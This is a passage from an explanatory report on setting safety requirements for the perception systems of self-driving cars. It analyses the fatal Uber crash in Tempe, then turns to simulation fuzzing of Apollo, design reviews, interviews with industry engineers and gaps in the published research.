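| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
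| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted each object's path from its class and its earlier positions. It normally predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would travel along that lane. It assigned no direction of travel to objects in the class "other", so it treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new.

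The system also had no built-in assumption about where pedestrians away from a crosswalk would go. It could still predict from such a person's measured speed that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one.

### Why a miss rate would not have caught it

The software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second. From 72 km/h, the car therefore needed about 42 metres to stop, so it had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before the impact. By then it had been detecting the woman for 3.4 seconds, or 34 updates at ten per second.

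According to the NTSB, the system tracked her until the crash. If a miss means that the detector doesn't report an object, the miss rate was zero as the car approached her. By the stopped-car safety case's count, the crash therefore happened with no misses, although that safety case assumes a crash requires 14.

A score that also requires the correct class would have counted every update as an error, but such a rare case could still go unnoticed in an average over many pedestrians.

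Discarding the earlier positions was so harmful because a tracker needs them to calculate speed. Suppose each position may be wrong by 50 centimetres, as SMIRK's requirement allows. A speed calculated from two positions can then be wrong by 1 metre divided by the time between them. Over a tenth of a second, that is 10 metres per second, which is too large an error for the tracker to tell whether someone is walking. Over two seconds, it is half a metre per second, which is small enough. A limit on position error therefore protects a crossing pedestrian only if the tracker keeps the earlier positions.

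A rule against changing classes, like the one in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, would have flagged the software's changing classifications as the car approached the woman. But a stable class might not have saved her. The software classified her continuously as a bicycle from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before the impact, and for most of that time it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, when she was actually walking across it.

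The NTSB attributes the wrong predictions to a combination of the wrong class, the lost history and the lack of any provision for people who cross away from a crosswalk. One way to cover all three is a requirement that limits the error in the predicted position. For example, the system might have to predict the position of any object near the car's path two seconds ahead to within 1 metre, whatever the object's class. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 2.8 metres in that time, so a prediction that she would stay still would fail the requirement.

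### The delay before braking

The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres away. It then suppressed braking for one second, during which the car travelled almost 19 metres. Uber had added this delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. During the delay, the software was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. However, the software did not alert the operator until the second had passed.

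The delay works like a confirmation rule that needs ten updates, except that it starts only when there is no time left. A one-second check 5 seconds before impact would have done no harm. If Uber had set a maximum hourly rate of needless hard braking, it could at least have judged whether the delay was necessary and how short it could be.

Removing only the delay would have changed little. Even with immediate full braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car would have needed almost 27 metres to stop. Uber had also ruled out hard braking when it could only reduce the speed of an unavoidable impact.

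Without that rule and the delay, and with braking building up at the permitted rate, the car would have hit the woman at roughly 50 km/h instead of 63. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* states that Uber later raised its limit on how fast braking may build up, from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. With that change as well, the impact speed would have been about 35 km/h. For a 49-year-old, the injury model in *EPSM* gives a probability of death of 31% at 63 km/h, 7% at 50 and 2% at 35. A requirement that counts only collisions would count all three impacts equally.

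Concern about false alarms was reasonable in itself, because needless braking can cause rear-end crashes. Uber's test cars had 37 earlier crashes and incidents in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB's list doesn't give causes, so it doesn't show how many of these 25 crashes, if any, began with a false detection.

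### The operator as a safety measure

Uber relied on the operator to deal with emergencies. She was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up only about a second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

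In the earlier risk-budget example, the detector may miss one pedestrian in 1,100 if the driver rescues 99% of failures. If the driver looks away a third of the time and rescues every failure otherwise, the detector may miss only one in 37,000.

According to research that the NTSB cites, people are worse at noticing an automated system's failures when it seldom fails. The driver's rescue rate therefore depends on the detector's failure rate. An AND gate that multiplies the detector's failure rate by a fixed probability that the driver fails to intervene overstates the benefit of a better detector.

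Redundant sensors didn't help either, because they all fed the same prediction software. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency brake was a separate system that could detect pedestrians, but Uber had disabled it during self-driving because its radar could interfere with Uber's and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. When Thatcham, a British research organisation, recreated the crash on a test track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

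### How much one crash can show

Before the crash, Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. By the zero-failure bound, 50,000 passes without hitting a pedestrian would support a collision rate below one in about 17,000 passes, even though the flaw may have been present on every pass. The flaw mattered only when someone crossed in front of the car away from a crosswalk, so the bound should count those encounters instead of passes. Nobody knows how many there were. They must have happened sometimes, because operators told the NTSB that they occasionally met people crossing this way, and Uber trained operators for it.

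After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes and to allow for people crossing anywhere. It then replayed the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. Uber reported that this version classified the woman correctly from 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before that impact.

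This result is encouraging but weak. The new version contained other changes, so the replay doesn't show which change mattered, and the developers already knew the case they were testing. Uber also told the NTSB that removing the delay had not led to more hard braking for false alarms, but its cars were driving at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h) on a one-mile loop at the time. The stopping distance at 25 mph is less than a third of that at 45 mph.

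A single crash can disprove an assumption, such as that the operator will step in, but it isn't enough to estimate a failure rate, because investigators study fatal crashes and seldom the times when the same flaw did no harm. The findings also depend on what the investigators set out to explain. The NTSB devoted much of its analysis to Uber's safety culture and supervision of operators, and didn't specify numerically how well the perception software should have performed.

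### Finding such failures without an accident

Simulation can produce failures in larger numbers. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes an automated search for scenarios in which perception errors make the open-source driving software Apollo misbehave. In one run, Apollo detected a pedestrian and planned a path that allowed for them. It then lost the pedestrian for a few frames and planned a new path as if the road were clear. It detected the pedestrian again too late to avoid a collision.

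In this run, a few misses were enough to cause a crash, compared with 14 in the stopped-car case, because the planner acted on the gap immediately.

The search also found false positives, including a run in which the car stopped for an obstacle that didn't exist. In four other runs, Apollo hit no one but failed to reach its destination. It had detected the pedestrian only at close range, after choosing its path, and then followed the pedestrian instead of waiting for them to pass. Neither a miss rate nor a collision rate describes this behaviour well. Because the search is designed to find failures, the number it finds doesn't indicate how often they would occur on the road.

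Engineers can also look for missing safeguards by reviewing a system's documented design. *Safety of Perception System for Automated Driving* (2022) reports a safety assessment of Apollo 7.0's perception system for one 3.4-kilometre stretch of the A270, a Dutch highway. The analysts described the operational design domain, identified and rated the hazards, and set safety goals for the whole system. They used fault trees to turn these into goals for individual components, then wrote separate sets of requirements for the conventional software and for the learned components. Finally, they compared each requirement with Apollo's documented design and recorded a verdict with the reason.

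A review of this kind could have caught much of what went wrong in Tempe. The software discarded an object's history, had no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and delayed emergency braking. These were all properties of the design, so a reviewer could have found them without test data. But estimating how often the classifier would confuse a woman pushing a bicycle with a vehicle requires data, so a favourable design review doesn't show that the detector's error rate is low enough.

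### What engineers say about breaking requirements down

Published safety cases come mostly from researchers, and carmakers seldom disclose how they set their targets. For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) asked 19 people from five companies how they set theirs, in seven group interviews between December 2021 and April 2022. The participants included product owners, system architects, machine-learning engineers, test engineers and a safety engineer.

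Breaking requirements down came up in every interview, and 90% of participants discussed it, though not necessarily because they had trouble with it. Some described the procedure that the standards assume. One participant started from a goal of no more than one collision in a billion hours, then sketched the system's architecture and divided the goal among its parts. Another rejected this approach for self-driving cars, saying that nobody could capture the vehicle's behaviour in requirements written in advance. That participant's team expected to start with a rough set of requirements and find out through road tests how the car should behave.

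Requirements get harder to derive closer to the learned component. One engineer could use the system's requirements to work out roughly how accurate a function must be, but not how precisely people have to label the training images. That depends on how the software uses the labels, so the requirement passes through several teams, and information can be lost each time a team restates it. Another participant warned that small errors in the data can sometimes ruin the whole system's performance instead of reducing it slightly. If so, engineers can't simply divide the system's tolerable error among the sensors, labels and model.

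Participants also had trouble choosing numerical targets. One asked whether recognising 99% of the objects is good enough, and whether a recall of 100% is acceptable with a precision of only 50%. Answering either question requires knowing the hazard, the encounter rate and how the planner behaves. Two interviewees said clients sometimes specify targets that are clear and precise but unachievable. One participant said the data the client supplied made it impossible to reach the required accuracy.

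One interviewee explained how redundancy makes the targets achievable. The team uses several algorithms and sensors in parallel, so they are very unlikely to all miss the same pedestrian. The interviewee called this "a way to try and get reasonable requirements on every perception component". The AND gate in a fault tree is based on the same reasoning.

If a pedestrian is in the car's path once every ten hours, a goal of one collision in a billion hours allows the car to miss one pedestrian in 100 million. With three detectors that can each trigger the brakes, each detector could miss one pedestrian in 460, provided their failures were independent. The interview doesn't show whether the company tests for shared failures.

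The participants could not disclose their actual targets for confidentiality reasons, so the study can't show whether the numbers used in industry have a better basis than the published ones. Habibullah and colleagues recruited through an open call to the Swedish car industry, their own contacts and the contacts of those contacts. They argue that the sample is still fairly representative, because few new topics appeared after the fifth interview. This suggests that they found most of the topics that matter to people in this network, but a company elsewhere might work differently. The interviews also can't show whether teams that break requirements down carefully build safer cars, because nobody compared the participants' answers with how their vehicles performed.

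### Gaps in the literature

Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, looked for solutions in published research, but do not state how many papers they reviewed. Of the 18 challenges they list, five concern specifying concepts such as "pedestrian", five concern varying conditions, three concern traceability and five concern data. None of the 18 is how to calculate an error rate from a tolerable accident rate, although they note that little work derives safety requirements for learned components systematically.

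They find that traceability is especially poorly supported. Retraining changes a model's behaviour while the requirements stay the same, and most research on traceability and machine learning uses machine learning to manage requirements instead of tracing requirements for machine learning. They recommend giving each link a "satisfaction argument" that explains why meeting the lower requirement is enough to meet the higher one. The safety case for the stopped car comes close to this, because it states how misses lead to a crash and lets others check the steps.

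Shahbeigi and Hawkins also criticise AMLAS for not explaining in detail how to write requirements for a model, judge them or show that they trace back to the system. The criticism carries some weight because Hawkins co-wrote AMLAS. Their own lane-centring case, published the same year, only partly fills this gap.

Robustness has no agreed definition either. Researchers tend to study one kind of disturbance, such as image noise, without asking what the car is doing at the time. Missing a speed-limit sign is less dangerous on an empty highway than on a busy one. For the same reason, Shahbeigi and Hawkins warn that engineers can't tell from a component's recall alone whether it is safe.

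Labels can also be wrong, which affects tests as well as training. In an experiment that Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite, people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average gave only 81% of them the same label both times. Pedestrians are easier to recognise than categories of web page, so labels for driving data should be more consistent, but even a small error rate matters when the target is strict. If one in 100 labelled pedestrians in a test set is actually a signpost or a shadow, a perfect detector will appear to miss 1% of pedestrians. No amount of such data could show that the detector meets a limit of 0.1% until someone has checked the apparent misses by hand.
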